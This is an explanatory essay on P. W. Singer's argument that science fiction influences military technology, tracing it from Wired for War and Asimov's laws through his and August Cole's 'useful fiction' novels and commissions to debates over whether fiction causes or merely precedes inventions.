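# P. W. Singer on science fiction's influence on military technology

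## What Singer argued in "Wired for War"

In *Wired for War* (2009), a book about military robots, the American political scientist Peter Warren Singer argued that science fiction shapes what engineers build and what armed forces ask for. Singer, who writes about the future of war, studied at Princeton, earned a doctorate in government at Harvard and became known for his work at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. According to P.W. Singer's *Full Site Text* (2026), a plain-text copy of his website, he was the youngest scholar ever to become a senior fellow there. His first books were about companies that sell military services and about child soldiers. He has since applied his argument about science fiction in his work with the writer August Cole. They produce "useful fiction", their name for stories that include nonfiction research and aim to inform or change real decisions.

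In CNAS's *Special Abu Muqawama Interview* (2009), Singer told a defense blog that US forces had no robots on the ground when they went into Iraq in 2003. They had 150 by the end of 2004, 2,400 a year later and over 12,000 by the spring of 2009, along with about 7,000 drones in the air. Singer compared these early models to the Model T Ford and thought robots might matter more than the atomic bomb. In his view, robots change how people fight, as the bomb and the machine gun did, but they also change who fights, because machines take over some of the fighting.

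Hardly anyone was writing about robots in war, and Singer attributed this to the subject's air of science fiction. In Berch and Singer's *P.W. Singer, Wired For War* (2009), a public discussion on the online forum The WELL, he recalled many warnings that a serious book on robots would ruin his career. At the time, he was coordinating defense policy for Barack Obama's presidential campaign. He still spent several years interviewing robot scientists, science fiction authors, generals, 19-year-old drone pilots who fought from Nevada, Iraqi insurgents, and lawyers at human rights organizations. He took another risk by including both scholarly footnotes and jokes about Wookiees in the book.

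The US Army, the US Navy and the Royal Air Force all put *Wired for War* on their professional reading lists. A reviewer in American Scientist complained of its "caffeinated, technology-hyping" style and many allusions to science fiction.

### How a story reaches a laboratory or a headquarters

Singer made his case about fiction in the chapter "What Inspires Them: Science Fiction's Impact on Science Reality". ACADIA, an association for computer-aided design in architecture, reprinted it in its 2009 proceedings. In the abstract, Singer made the broad claim that science fiction helps shape the real environment people make for themselves.

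Singer was drawn to science fiction's influence on military technology by how freely people talked about it. In *Military 2.0* (2009), an interview with *Mother Jones*, he listed this openness among the surprises of his research and said that fiction influenced "what the scientists build and what the military asked to be built". Elsewhere in his interviews, he claimed that fiction also inspires people to do such work and influences the terms in which they argue about right and wrong. The kind of evidence differs for each of these four claims.

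The first kind of influence is inspiration. Singer describes the novelists in his book as the people who inspire the robot scientists, and he offers himself as a small example, a boy with *Star Wars* bedsheets who grew up to consult for the Pentagon. A fuller example is Donna Shirley, an aerospace engineer and later director of the Science Fiction Museum, whom Singer quotes on the genre's purpose. According to Voices of Oklahoma's *Donna Shirley Transcript*, an oral history, she became interested in Mars and space exploration when she read Arthur C. Clarke's novel *The Sands of Mars*. She enrolled in engineering although her adviser told her that girls could not be engineers, and she worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory from 1966 to 1998. The high point came in July 1997, when the rover Sojourner drove on Mars. Her career was civilian, and Clarke's novel influenced it whether or not Sojourner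 resembled anything in the book.

Science fiction also has a more specific influence when it depicts a device. Singer's stock example is the handheld communicator in *Star Trek*. In TED's *Drones, war, science fiction, cybercrime* (2013), he described someone in a laboratory who sees it on television and decides to make it real, but he named neither the engineer nor the laboratory. The show gives such an engineer an idea of what the device should do and how a person would hold it, but not the batteries, the radio or the rest of the engineering.

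Science fiction's influence can also mislead. Singer said in 2016 that military futurists are just as likely as game developers to imagine giant robots out of science fiction as the future of war, as reported in *Military consultant speaks to what games get right* (Wawro, 2016). If someone objects that this is unrealistic, the answer is that robots are supposed to look that way. The PackBots that were defusing bombs in Iraq looked nothing like these giant robots.

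Among the customers, the officers who decide what to ask for, Singer's favorite example is a US Marine Corps colonel. In Popular Science's *Robots at War* (2009), the colonel says he got the idea for a system from watching *The Empire Strikes Back* with his children. In *Mother Jones*, the film is "this *Star Wars* movie", and the colonel thinks it would be cool to have something like that. Singer named neither the colonel nor the system in these interviews, so readers can't use them to check what the Marines ended up with.

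His other example from inside the services comes from the Air Force's research laboratory, where people told him they had named a weapon the Phaser, after the ray gun in *Star Trek*, because a name that sounded like science fiction was more likely to win funding. P.W. Singer's *The Book*, the page that introduces *Wired for War* on its website, says more generally that people who develop new technologies consciously draw on science fiction when they pitch to the Pentagon. In the Phaser's case, science fiction influenced the budget, since the engineers already had the weapon in mind and went to *Star Trek* for a name that funders would recognize. The same association with science fiction that helped them sell it nearly kept Singer from writing about such weapons.

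Singer also told CNAS that the best parallel to the robots of 2009 was the First World War, when armies began to use machines that had been science fiction a few years before. He said that H. G. Wells's story "The Land Ironclads" (1903) inspired Winston Churchill to champion the tank. He also said that A. A. Milne, who later wrote *Winnie-the-Pooh*, was among the first to raise the idea of using airplanes in war, and that Arthur Conan Doyle and Jules Verne were among the first to raise the full use of submarines. Only the Churchill example is a claim that a story influenced a decision, since Singer credited the other three writers with raising ideas early. Ellis notes in *Decoding the Origins of H. G. Wells's 'The Land Ironclads'* that most war historians consider the British officer Ernest Swinton responsible for making the tank possible, and that Wells annoyed Swinton by claiming authority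 over the invention.

According to the reviewer in American Scientist, Singer devotes a whole chapter to the idea that science fiction writers have a better record of predicting the future than professional analysts do. The reviewer called the argument dubious. In January 2010, podcast hosts asked Singer why science fiction predicts better than government does, according to Gizmodo's *P. W. Singer Welcomes Our Robot Overlords in Episode 3*. But if an engineer built a device because of a story, the story partly caused its own prediction to come true, so its success is weaker evidence that the writer was better at foreseeing the future than the analysts.

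Singer's claim about ethics starts from science fiction's effect on people who don't build technology. In *The 3 Laws May Not Be Enough To Guide Robot Warriors*, a 2009 interview with the website io9, Singer said that science fiction takes some of the shock out of "future shock", the disorientation people feel when change comes too fast. It lets them imagine a technology before they encounter it, and gives them a frame of reference that they continue to use when they have to judge the real thing.

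As an example, Singer told Popular Science about a meeting at Human Rights Watch, where he asked who should be held accountable, and under which law, when a drone strike in Afghanistan or Pakistan kills the wrong person. Two senior leaders began to argue in front of him. One cited the Geneva Conventions, and the other cited the Prime Directive, the rule in *Star Trek* that forbids explorers to interfere with other societies. Singer gave io9 a somewhat different account, in which two leaders of a human rights organization debated whether the combat in *Star Trek* is realistic, because the answer might show whether its fictional codes could guide real choices. These may be two moments from one meeting, or one moment that changed in the retelling. Both accounts are anecdotes that Singer told journalists while promoting a book, and they are better evidence that people talk this way than of any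 particular detail.

The scene showed Singer how far fiction's influence reached, and that lawyers were "grasping at straws" because nobody had written rules for these weapons. The lack of rules helps to explain fiction's influence, since people with a settled body of law on drones would have had less need to draw on *Star Trek*.

### Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics

Roboticists have a piece of fiction of their own to reach for. Isaac Asimov, an American writer and biochemist, gave the robots in his stories three built-in rules, which Singer restated in *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong* (2009):

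- First Law: a robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
- Second Law: a robot must obey the orders of human beings, except where an order conflicts with the First Law.
- Third Law: a robot must protect its own existence, so long as this does not conflict with the First or Second Law.

Singer told io9 that every roboticist knows Asimov's laws by heart and that they have become the reference point for discussions of robot ethics. This is partly because of the frame of reference he had described, and partly because the field lacks a clear code of ethics. He raised where to find such a code, and who decides what gets built, as open questions in Popular Science. A student who asks a roboticist about ethics wants some answer, and Asimov's is short and easy to remember.

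Singer thought Asimov's laws of robotics were a poor answer for the real world, most plainly for military robots. The First Law forbids a robot to harm people, which is what an armed robot is built to do. The laws bind only a machine that makes its own choices, and a person at a console chose the targets and fired for the Predator drones of 2009, so those drones arguably broke no law. But Singer argued that armies had already begun to hand such choices to machines. He pointed to Counter Rocket, Artillery and Mortar, a system in Baghdad that shot down incoming rockets automatically. Soldiers could switch it on and off, but rockets arrived too fast for anyone to choose its targets.

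That system targeted rockets and protected people, so Asimov might have approved of it. Singer worried about what would come next. He had heard officials and engineers justify each increase in autonomy with a limit that sounded safe, such as allowing a robot to shoot back but not shoot first, or to shoot at tanks but not at the people inside them. The tank limit fails because destroying a crewed tank harms the crew, even if the robot's instructions name only the tank as the target. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was funding research on armed, autonomous systems, including a project titled "Taking Man Out of the Loop".

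The other two laws also fail in an army. A robot that obeyed the Second Law as written would take orders from any human, including the enemy, and would refuse its own commander's order to fire, because the First Law takes precedence. The Third Law would give the robot a survival instinct, which would defeat the purpose of sending it. A US officer told Singer that when a robot dies, nobody has to write to its mother. In Brookings' *Gaming the Robot Revolution*, an essay on whether machines might revolt, Singer explained that the military buys robots as a substitute for human risk and loss.

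Another problem is that Asimov wrote the laws to drive plots, and many of his robot stories are about machines that follow the rules and still go wrong. The Three Laws are therefore an odd example for the chapter's thesis. They have greatly influenced what roboticists say about ethics but, judging by the weapons Singer described, have had almost no influence on what the Pentagon bought.

### Writers who advise the government

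In most of these examples, the soldier reads the book or sees the film without any contact with the writer. But some novelists also work directly for the government, and the website for *Wired for War* advertises them as authors who "quietly consult for the military".

Greg Bear, a prominent example, wrote hard science fiction, which stays close to real science. He advised the US Army, the CIA, Microsoft and Sandia National Laboratories, which does research on nuclear weapons. His novel *Darwin's Radio* had helped inspire a government conference on biological threats, which he had just headlined when he was interviewed for *Turning Dreams into Reality*, an unsigned profile from those years. An Air Force lieutenant colonel said he had cited Bear's work in a footnote to a project proposal, and defended the citation by asking how many science fiction books have appendices and glossaries.

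Bear belonged to SIGMA, a group of science fiction writers who offer the government advice. Its founder, Arlan Andrews, a writer who had also worked in the White House science office, held that people who do not read science fiction are not qualified to talk about the future. According to the profile, SIGMA worked closely with the Department of Homeland Security after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and influenced it to set up an agency for long-shot research, the Homeland Security Advanced Research Projects Agency. This probably overstates the group's influence, since Congress wrote the agency into the 2002 law that created the department. Bear and other writers did speak at a government conference in 2007, where Jay Cohen, the head of the department's science directorate, defended spending one percent of his budget on such projects by saying that terrorists in the caves of Tora Bora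 were rolling the dice with all of their money.

Bear thought officials listened partly because much of his fiction is about conflict, and people who lead a military life tend to choose books about it. Techno-thrillers such as Tom Clancy's, suspense novels built on realistic detail about weapons and technology, also spread ideas to people who don't read science fiction. Bear said that President Harry Truman loved science fiction, and that Ronald Reagan wrote promotional quotes for authors and accepted papers from them while he was president.

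Bear called all this a "back and forth" between dreams and reality, but he mostly described how writers supply the dreams, engineers make them real, and readers pilot the result. His life is better evidence of influence in the other direction, from laboratories and armed forces to writers. The son of a Navy man, he grew up on naval bases in California, Japan and the Philippines. As an adult he met with people who work on the threat of biological attack, and he wrote *Quantico*, a thriller about young FBI agents who hunt a homegrown terrorist. A novelist with that access could plausibly learn what an agency's staff fear and put it in a book that some of them then read. The profile describes his access but doesn't trace any scene in *Quantico* to a briefing.

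### Video games and the drone called Charlene

Video games show the influence in both directions more clearly. Singer drafted a chapter on them for *Wired for War*, titled "Meet the Sims -- And Kill Them", but cut it because the book was already long. He told Berch and readers on The WELL that the chapter covered the armed forces' growing use of game technology, for which companies such as Sony and Microsoft had already paid the research costs. It also told the story of *America's Army*, a game the military developed to help with recruiting, which became a huge hit.

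By 2013 Singer was arguing that games influenced technology as novels once had. Novels had that influence in Wells's day, he told TED, because they were the main form of entertainment. Film and television came next, with *Star Trek* as the great example, followed by games. He had an example from his own work as a consultant on *Call of Duty: Black Ops II*, a 2012 shooting game. He had worked on the concept for a drone called Charlene, a small helicopter with four rotors. "Now defense contractors are trying to make Charlene real," he said.

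Singer thought this "flips the relationship" between the military and everyone else. In the older pattern, called spin-out, the armed forces paid for the research and the technology then moved to civilian use. Armies flew airplanes by the tens of thousands in the First World War, for example, and civilians began to carry cargo in them in 1919. Now the military had to learn spin-in, which meant adopting civilian technology or ideas.

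The reversal is real for hardware, and the armed forces' reliance on Sony's and Microsoft's research is a better example of it than the drone Charlene. If Singer's account is right, the contractors took an idea from the game, and ideas had been passing from fiction to military technology since "The Land Ironclads". This idea did not have a purely civilian source either. Singer was a defense scholar who had spent years interviewing the people who build and fly military drones, and around the same time he was working on a Pentagon project about emerging technologies. Some of what he had learned from the armed forces presumably went into the game before the contractors took anything from it. He did not name the contractors, and as one of the drone's designers he was obviously fond of the story.

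In 2009 Singer was collecting other people's accounts of films and novels that had given them ideas. In the Charlene story, four years later, he was helping to invent the thing that, by his account, engineers were copying. He was also already working on the novel that became *Ghost Fleet*.

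## How the argument became "useful fiction"

Singer and August Cole wrote *Ghost Fleet* (2015), a novel about a war between the United States and China, to influence real events, as earlier novelists had done unintentionally. Cole had covered the defense industry for the *Wall Street Journal*, and both men had grown up reading Tom Clancy, Arthur Conan Doyle and William Gibson. Singer told the journalist Jeremy Hsu, in *Ghost Fleet's Fiction Aims to Shape Minds on Future Wars*, that fiction had changed the real world "time and again", by inspiring ideas or by warning of dangers. He and Cole wrote for the civilian and military leaders who could act on a warning. Their model was Clancy, whose thrillers had led people to enlist and a president to ask him in for advice. Singer also noticed that officers who had never opened his nonfiction were reading advance copies of the novel.

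Before *Ghost Fleet* came out, an interviewer asked Singer whether the novel might become a self-fulfilling prophecy. In Gizmodo's *How Ghost Fleet Nails The Perfect Vision of World War III*, he answered that the hope was "different than the typical nexus between science fiction and the real world". He wanted the novel to prevent the war it describes by inspiring some policies and correcting some mistakes. The *Star Trek* communicator counts as a success for fiction if somebody builds one, but nobody can observe a war that a novel prevented. At most, people can look for smaller changes along the way, such as a safer supply of microchips.

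Writers had tried this before. Conan Doyle meant his 1914 story "Danger!" to warn Britain about submarines, as Hsu recounts. Many British admirals scoffed at the idea that a civilized nation would torpedo defenseless merchant ships, but in 1915 German submarines began attacking any that were headed for Britain. Singer and Cole hoped to be more convincing by adding evidence to their fiction.

### *Ghost Fleet* and *Burn-In*

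In *Ghost Fleet*, the Chinese Communist Party has fallen, and a group of businessmen and military leaders called the Directorate runs China. With Russian help, it attacks US forces in the Pacific and occupies Hawaii. The attackers hack a Pentagon intelligence agency, knock out American satellites and cripple the F-35 fighter through infected microchips in its supply chain. The US Navy has to bring back old ships from its reserve, the "ghost fleet" of the title. On Oahu, residents and surviving troops fight the occupiers with tactics that insurgents used against Americans in Iraq and Afghanistan.

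When the two began work (they have given both 2012 and 2013 as the year), people in national security were thinking mostly about terrorism and insurgency. Singer and Cole (2025) write in *Ghost Fleet, Ten Years Later* that many also believed the United States could coax China into becoming a partner. The two expected rivalry instead. They also thought that military plans ignored or glossed over cyber weapons, increasingly autonomous drones and the American defense industry's weak supply chain. The early defeats in the novel come partly from relying on advanced equipment that doesn't work as intended, so the old ships are part of the argument as well as the plot.

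For their research, they met people who might fight in such a war. Singer told Sharon Weinberger, the national security editor of *The Intercept*, that these included destroyer captains, fighter pilots and Chinese generals, as well as venture capitalists, private military contractors and anonymous hackers. Some of these meetings changed the book. Singer doubted that hackers outside government would stay out of a great-power war, and found that people at the military's Cyber Command weren't even considering that such hackers might join one. In the novel, the hacker group Anonymous cripples the Directorate's ability to wage cyberwar. For an air combat scene, the pilots supplied the maneuvers and their own mixed feelings about sharing the sky with drones.

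The novel has roughly 400 endnotes (Gizmodo counted 374 citations over 23 pages). Singer told Weinberger that the notes showed readers the technology was real and protected the authors from the charge of revealing secrets, which Clancy had faced. One hack in the story uses radio waves to reach computers that are cut off from any network. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden had revealed that the US National Security Agency was doing this to others, but in the novel an American agency is the target.

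The endnotes are better evidence for the weapons than for the war. Cole said that he and Singer had reversed some big assumptions, starting with the assumption that the Communist Party would keep running China. An endnote can show that a hack has been done, but not that a Directorate will take power or decide to invade Hawaii. A reader who checks the weapons and finds them real may trust the politics more than the research justifies.

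*Burn-In* (2020) applies the same method to AI and robotics inside the United States. Lara Keegan, an FBI agent who once ran robots for a Marine squad, hunts a terrorist in Washington with a robot partner called TAMS. Singer explained in Task & Purpose's *Futurist P.W. Singer on military computing, the mind-blowing rise of AI* that TAMS combined the software of Siri or Alexa with the hardware of existing robots, both "moved slightly forward". Every cyberattack in the book had already happened or been demonstrated by a hacker at the DEF CON convention. Keegan knows about soldiers who held funerals for their PackBots and tells herself not to be like them, but she comes to trust TAMS.

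Singer was also writing against earlier fiction about robots. Robots had risen up against people in fiction since the play *R.U.R.* in the 1920s, and he thought this plot had affected real debates about "killer robots" at the Pentagon and the United Nations. *Burn-In* is about an industrial revolution instead, and Keegan's husband, a lawyer, is out of work because AI does his job.

### What the stories are supposed to do

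Cole and Singer describe the method most fully in *Thinking The Unthinkable With Useful Fiction*, a paper for the Canadian military. They say useful fiction should entertain as well as educate, and can be a novel, a commissioned short story or a graphic novel. Cole coined its other name, FICINT, short for "fictional intelligence", on the model of HUMINT and SIGINT, the terms for intelligence from human sources and from intercepted signals. FICINT combines story and research deliberately, whereas Jules Verne and the creator of *Star Trek* influenced the real world "inadvertently".

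Cole and Singer claim three benefits. The first is that a story puts research in a setting readers can grasp, even if they have no background in the subject. Cole's "Automated Valor", which the British Army commissioned to explore land warfare 20 years ahead, begins in the middle of an attack, from the viewpoint of a 24-year-old driving an infantry fighting vehicle. The reader learns about autonomous weapons, a new kind of British citizenship and the possible end of NATO while following the driver. Cole and Singer support this claim by citing the political scientists J. Furman Daniel and Paul Musgrave on "synthetic experience", the impressions of world politics that people gain from fiction and then use much as they use real experience.

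The second benefit is emotion, which Cole and Singer think leads people to act in a way that understanding alone does not. The third is attention. People read novels for pleasure and recommend them to colleagues, which they don't do with PowerPoint presentations. Cole and Singer compare this kind of fiction to a fruit smoothie with spinach hidden in it, because the story gets research to policymakers who would ignore a white paper.

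A story can move its readers and spread widely while teaching them something false. Films often do this with hackers, who go "clickety clack" on a keyboard until the system gives way. So the case for calling such fiction useful depends on the quality of its research, which is mostly what Cole and Singer's rules are about.

### The rules

Cole and Singer contrast FICINT with the work of Hollywood writers whom the CIA invited to advise it after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In their account, the writers knew nothing about al-Qaeda and came up with movie plots.

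A useful story, by contrast, takes place in the real world, preferably somewhere readers will recognize, such as Union Station in Washington. Its characters act as real people would, and things go wrong for them. In *Burn-In*, an FBI agent's glasses can identify faces in a crowd, but they connect badly with the Washington police's older equipment because the two agencies have different budgets. *Star Wars* and *Star Trek*, which came up often in Singer's 2009 interviews, are set mostly in distant space. An officer who borrows an idea from them has to work out how to get it through a government purchasing system.

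The rule against "vaporware" is a sharper break with the fiction Singer praised in 2009. Any technology in the story must already exist or be in development. The communicator would have failed this test, and so would the drone Charlene, unless somebody was already working on one. A writer who follows the rule cannot give an engineer the first idea for a device, which was one of the main kinds of influence Singer had described. Such a story can only change how much attention a known device gets or what people expect to go wrong with it. The rule also limits what a successful forecast can prove. In 2020 Singer told Task & Purpose that the Navy had just tested a laser defense that had seemed like science fiction in *Ghost Fleet*. But the laser was already a prototype when the novel came out, so the Navy did not need the book to think of it.

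Stories must also stay close to the present. Cole and Singer paraphrase Arthur C. Clarke's view that a writer who goes more than a generation or two ahead moves from science into magic. That rules out the distant centuries of *Star Trek*, and it is also a criticism of the armed forces, whose plans for buying weapons sometimes run into the 2080s. *Burn-In* has no stated date, partly because Clarke's *2001* shows how badly a date can age. Readers have to work out when it is set from clues, such as Keegan's memory of her parents listening to Nine Inch Nails.

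"Most of all", Cole and Singer write in the paper, FICINT requires research as disciplined as that behind any nonfiction, and the writer must show the sources. Greg Bear's appendices and glossaries had been unusual in a novel, but Cole and Singer made such documentation a requirement. Showing the sources also answers an objection to the smoothie comparison, because a reader who can look up the ingredients is better placed than a child who can't taste the spinach. But this protects only readers who turn to the notes, and the method is meant for people who don't have time to read reports.

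The last rule is to tell a story with characters of some depth and an opponent who is not easily beaten. Someone once approached Cole and Singer with plans for a *Ghost Fleet* about American health care, but could not tell them who the characters were, and the project went no further. This rule differs little from the 2009 argument, since *Star Wars* already met it. But Cole and Singer also give characters an analytical purpose, arguing that seeing a scenario through people with different backgrounds guards against bias and can reveal things that a single point of view would miss.

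### "A Warning From Tomorrow"

Singer and Cole's story for the Cyberspace Solarium Commission is a small example of the method. Congress had created the commission to propose a strategy against major cyberattacks, and its *CSC Final Report* (2020) ran to 182 pages. According to Cole and Singer, the commission worried that people would ignore the report, as they had ignored long reports on terrorism before September 11. So the report opens with the two-page story, before the table of contents.

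The intended readers were the people who write and pass laws, and the narrator is one of them, a Senate staffer who has spent a career hoping for an office with a window. The staffer now has one, in an emergency office across the river from Washington, and it overlooks a disaster. The Potomac is red because hackers made treatment plants release the wrong chemicals. Black smudges mark where hijacked delivery drones and air taxis crashed into crowds. Refugees from a toxic railroad accident in Baltimore are camping in the parks. The government says they can go home, but nobody knows whom to believe.

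Then the legislative director knocks. The senator has promised other committees a draft bill by tonight, and because no cars are online and the subway feels unsafe, staff will have to carry paper copies between offices. The narrator has taken most of the wording from a law passed after September 11, which an intern had to find on paper in the Library of Congress. The preamble presents the commission's diagnosis as a bill, a form its readers use at work. It says that the country came to depend on networks, connected them to the machines that run physical things, and failed to organize against the threat. The preamble breaks off at the words "the government of the United States must…" because the narrator can't think what should follow and concludes that "we're too late", whatever Congress passes now.

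After the story comes a letter from the two chairmen, Senator Angus King and Representative Mike Gallagher, calling for action on the report's more than 75 recommendations. These include that Congress create a National Cyber Director and new committees on cybersecurity, strengthen the government's cybersecurity agency, and plan for restarting the economy after an attack. An appendix contains draft bills, which give real staffers new legislation to use before a disaster, whereas the staffer in the story is copying an old law after one.

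The Internet Governance Project's *The Report of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission* (2020) mocked this "snazzy start" and asked why an expensive commission would open with the point of view of a mid-level Washington insider. The choice makes sense for readers who are insiders. In a comment quoted on Useful Fiction's website, Gallagher said the commission wanted readers to understand the potential consequences of inaction.

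The story does that well, but it does less to support the recommendations. It doesn't identify the attacker or show how a National Cyber Director would have stopped the water plants from being hacked. A reader could finish it badly frightened and support a quite different bill. The commission argues for its particular bills in the pages that follow.

### The company and its commissions

After the two novels, Singer and Cole received requests for more such work, and in 2021 they founded Useful Fiction LLC. The company draws on a network of writers, former military leaders, technologists, screenwriters and game designers. Singer and Cole say that by September 2025 it had worked with over 60 partners, including every US military service, members of NATO and Fortune 100 companies.

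Much of Useful Fiction's work is turning clients' documents into stories, as the case studies in its *Visualizing Strategies, Research, and Reports* show. For the Australian military, the company turned a 21-page paper on reforming officer education into a story about an embassy evacuation. The company says the story has had over a hundred times as many readers as the paper. For the Norwegian Army, it put the lessons of several wargames into a story called "Arctic Night". It also runs workshops, where officers practice writing stories and hear from speakers such as the writers of *Game of Thrones*.

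These jobs differ from *Ghost Fleet* in who chooses the message. Singer and Cole chose the novel's problems themselves, and thought most of the national security world was overlooking them. A client usually has a strategy already and wants people to adopt it. For a meeting of the Air Force's senior leaders, the company took the goals of the chief of staff, General C.Q. Brown, and imagined what success might look like 25 years later, including a recruiting poster, a format that leaves little room for the rule that things should go wrong.

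Special Operations Command has been a frequent customer. From 2022 its university worked with Singer and Cole on an anthology, in which Deep, Tallant and colleagues arranged stories by several authors into four "ages" of special operations, from 1941 to 2045. Singer and Cole also write for a wider audience in a monthly series published by the news site Defense One. *Across the line* (Singer and Cole, 2026), part of that series, depicts how Army infantry, armor and robots might fight together. Singer's list of his work in the field, *Useful Fiction*, also includes pieces for the House Armed Services Committee and the US intelligence community.

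They wrote a novel for the US Army, *Task Force Talon*, which they had completed by September 2025. It is meant to teach doctrine from Field Manual 3-0, the Army's guide to operations, and lessons from current wars and recent exercises. According to Army Times' *Army taps Ghost Fleet authors to write novel on multi-domain warfare* (2024), whose reporter had worked as a consultant for the company, the hero is Major Derek Washington. He joins a new unit in an allied country shortly before a large war reaches it. Enemy drones watch his soldiers constantly, and AI-generated video and audio target military families with disinformation. Singer told an Army audience that such a story can make members of an organization the heroes of a change rather than its victims.

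The lessons of *Operation LOCK-IN* (Cole and Singer, 2026) are more specific and more debatable. Special Operations Command asked for the scenario, and its university published the book in June 2026. The book's official page carries a notice that the views are the authors' own. Singer explained the plot and its lessons in *Envisioning the Future of SOF Warfare* (2026), a set of slides for a special operations conference.

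Around 2030, US intelligence learns that China is about to launch a major operation against an American ally. A team of Navy SEALs swims through the harbor of Dar es Salaam, in Tanzania, and attaches a mine to a Chinese freighter loaded with rare earth minerals. The mine will explode only if the ship moves. From Tampa, the head of Special Operations Command watches teams around the world carry out hundreds of similar missions. They choose targets that matter to China's supply chains and arms industry, or that would hurt its leaders, their supporters and their families politically and financially if attacked.

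The aim is to frighten those leaders out of starting the war. Singer based the operation on Chinese military writing about winning by influencing an opponent's mind, and about keeping order at home while causing disorder in the enemy's system. The operation uses both ideas against China. He also wanted to show special operators, who had spent two decades mostly fighting terrorists and insurgents, what they could do against a great power. He argued that only their command combines a presence in over 140 countries with long combat experience and relationships built over generations.

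Under the heading "Turning Fiction Into Reality", Singer ended by asking how the command could build the doctrine, training and technology to make the scenario possible. In 2015 he had hoped that *Ghost Fleet* would stay fiction, although he wanted some of the novel's remedies to come true. His new request is compatible with that hope, since the operation in *LOCK-IN* is supposed to prevent a war. But it is much closer to the reaction of the Marine colonel who watched *The Empire Strikes Back* and wanted something like it.

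The plan also depends on a guess about how people would react. Chinese leaders who discovered mines on civilian ships in neutral ports might lose their nerve, or they might decide that the war had already begun. Research can establish that such a mine is feasible and that Chinese officers write about the enemy's mind, but Singer and Cole had to invent the reaction that makes the plan work.

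## Does fiction cause the technology or only come before it?

In most of Singer's examples, a device appears in a story and something like it later appears in a laboratory or an arsenal. The story may have caused the device, the match may be a coincidence, or the writer and the engineer may have drawn on the same research. Telling these explanations apart takes evidence about the particular people involved.

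### Three explanations

According to Singer, stories inspire the people who build weapons and the people who buy them. The novelist Neal Stephenson made a related argument in his 2011 essay "Innovation Starvation". He wrote that the United States no longer seemed able to tackle big projects, partly because science fiction writers had stopped inspiring people to undertake them. In *Accidental Prophets and Texas Sharpshooters*, the science fiction writer James L. Cambias identifies two theories in Stephenson's essay. One is that clever children read science fiction and go into science. The other is that science fiction gives whole groups of engineers what Stephenson calls hieroglyphs, "simple, recognizable symbols on whose significance everyone agrees", such as the spaceship and the robot. If everyone already expects people to colonize Mars, an engineer who works on a nuclear rocket doesn't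 have to explain what it is for, and presumably finds it easier to get money.

This would explain how many people who have never met can work toward the same machine, which a story about one colonel and one film can't explain. Ed Finn, who founded a center at Arizona State University that brings writers and scientists together, describes a more everyday version of the idea in *Step Into the Free and Infinite Laboratory of the Mind*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. Stephenson suggested to him that a good story can replace many hours of PowerPoints and meetings because it gives everyone a shared understanding.

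The university's president challenged Stephenson to supply some new hieroglyphs, which led to *Hieroglyph* (2014), an anthology of seventeen stories and essays. Cambias, who wrote one of the stories, thinks it was a good book that failed at its purpose. The book's central image was a steel tower 20 kilometers high, and even the characters in that story wonder what the tower is for. Most of the other stories dealt with subjects already in the newspapers. Cambias believes the project could not have succeeded, because writers who set out to solve current problems stay stuck in the present. Robots and spaceships became icons by accident, after writers invented them as metaphors or to make a plot work. But he was writing only about a year after the book came out, and an icon might need decades to spread.

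Cambias is also sceptical about prediction. He compares science fiction writers to the Texas sharpshooter, who fires at a barn wall and then paints a target around the holes. People count the stories that came true and forget the many that did not. His list of misses includes antigravity, faster-than-light travel, mind reading and force fields, all at least as common in the genre as the communicator.

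Fictional weapons have a similar record. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Weapons*, British future-war writers after 1918 feared poison gas most, but their pessimism about its use in the next war proved largely unjustified. Death rays had been common in the magazines for decades when the laser seemed to confirm them in 1960. Cambias points out that real lasers behaved quite differently from ray guns, and that authors gave the new name to their old blasters. With so many imaginary weapons in print, some were bound to resemble real ones even if no engineer had read about them.

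This is a strong argument against treating fiction as prophecy. It is weaker against Singer's claim about influence, since a story can inspire an engineer even if many other stories came to nothing. Cambias accepts that this sometimes happens. The best-supported case he could find is the Taser, apparently inspired by the "electric rifle" in the old Tom Swift adventure books. Its name may include the hero's initials, though a name is not conclusive, as the Air Force's Phaser shows. Engineers' accounts of what inspired them also have a selection problem, because interviewers seek out the engineer who built something from *Star Trek* and not the many who loved the show and built nothing like it.

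The third explanation comes from Chris Hables Gray (1994), in *There Will Be War!*, a study of militaristic science fiction in the 1980s. Gray argues that this fiction and American military policy belonged to one "discourse system". Both were based on the assumptions that war was inevitable, that information and new technology would decide battles, and that soldiers would merge with their machines. The same people often produced both. Jerry Pournelle worked for Boeing and edited a top-secret study of strategy and missile technology before he became a novelist, and he later campaigned for Ronald Reagan's missile defense program. If a weapon resembles something in a Pournelle novel, the novel may have influenced the weapon, or both may have come from his years in the defense industry.

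Gray also describes cases where the armed forces influenced fiction. The writer Susan Shwartz attended a military conference and objected to an experiment in which researchers had put a computer chip in a dog's brain, as a step toward doing the same to pilots. She then wrote a story about cloned soldiers linked through computers. In 1944, the FBI investigated the magazine *Astounding Science-Fiction* because a story by Cleve Cartmill, "Deadline", described an atomic bomb in detail. Gray concludes that it was just an idea whose time had come.

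Gray still thinks there is a strong argument that science fiction influenced recent changes in war "to some extent", and he traces several examples himself. One is Robert Goddard, the American rocket pioneer, who read Wells's *The War of the Worlds* in 1898 and dedicated his life to finding a way to fly to Mars. Cambias uses Goddard as an example of technology influencing fiction. Early fictional travelers reached space by giant cannon or antigravity, and writers switched to rockets once Goddard and others were building them. Both accounts can be true, since fiction could have given Goddard the goal of reaching Mars before his work influenced later fiction. Gray's argument is therefore best read as a warning that establishing the direction of influence requires a record of who took what from whom, because resemblance alone can't show it.

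### Szilard and *The World Set Free*

A claim that a story caused a technology should pass four tests: the builder knew the story, said so at the time or left some other record of it, was not already pursuing the same idea, and took something specific from the story.

Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, is perhaps the most impressive example on Singer's side. In *The World Set Free*, Wells (1914) imagined people drawing enormous energy from uranium and thorium, and atomic bombs destroying the major cities. According to Gray, Szilard had read the novel by 1932 and "it had started him thinking".

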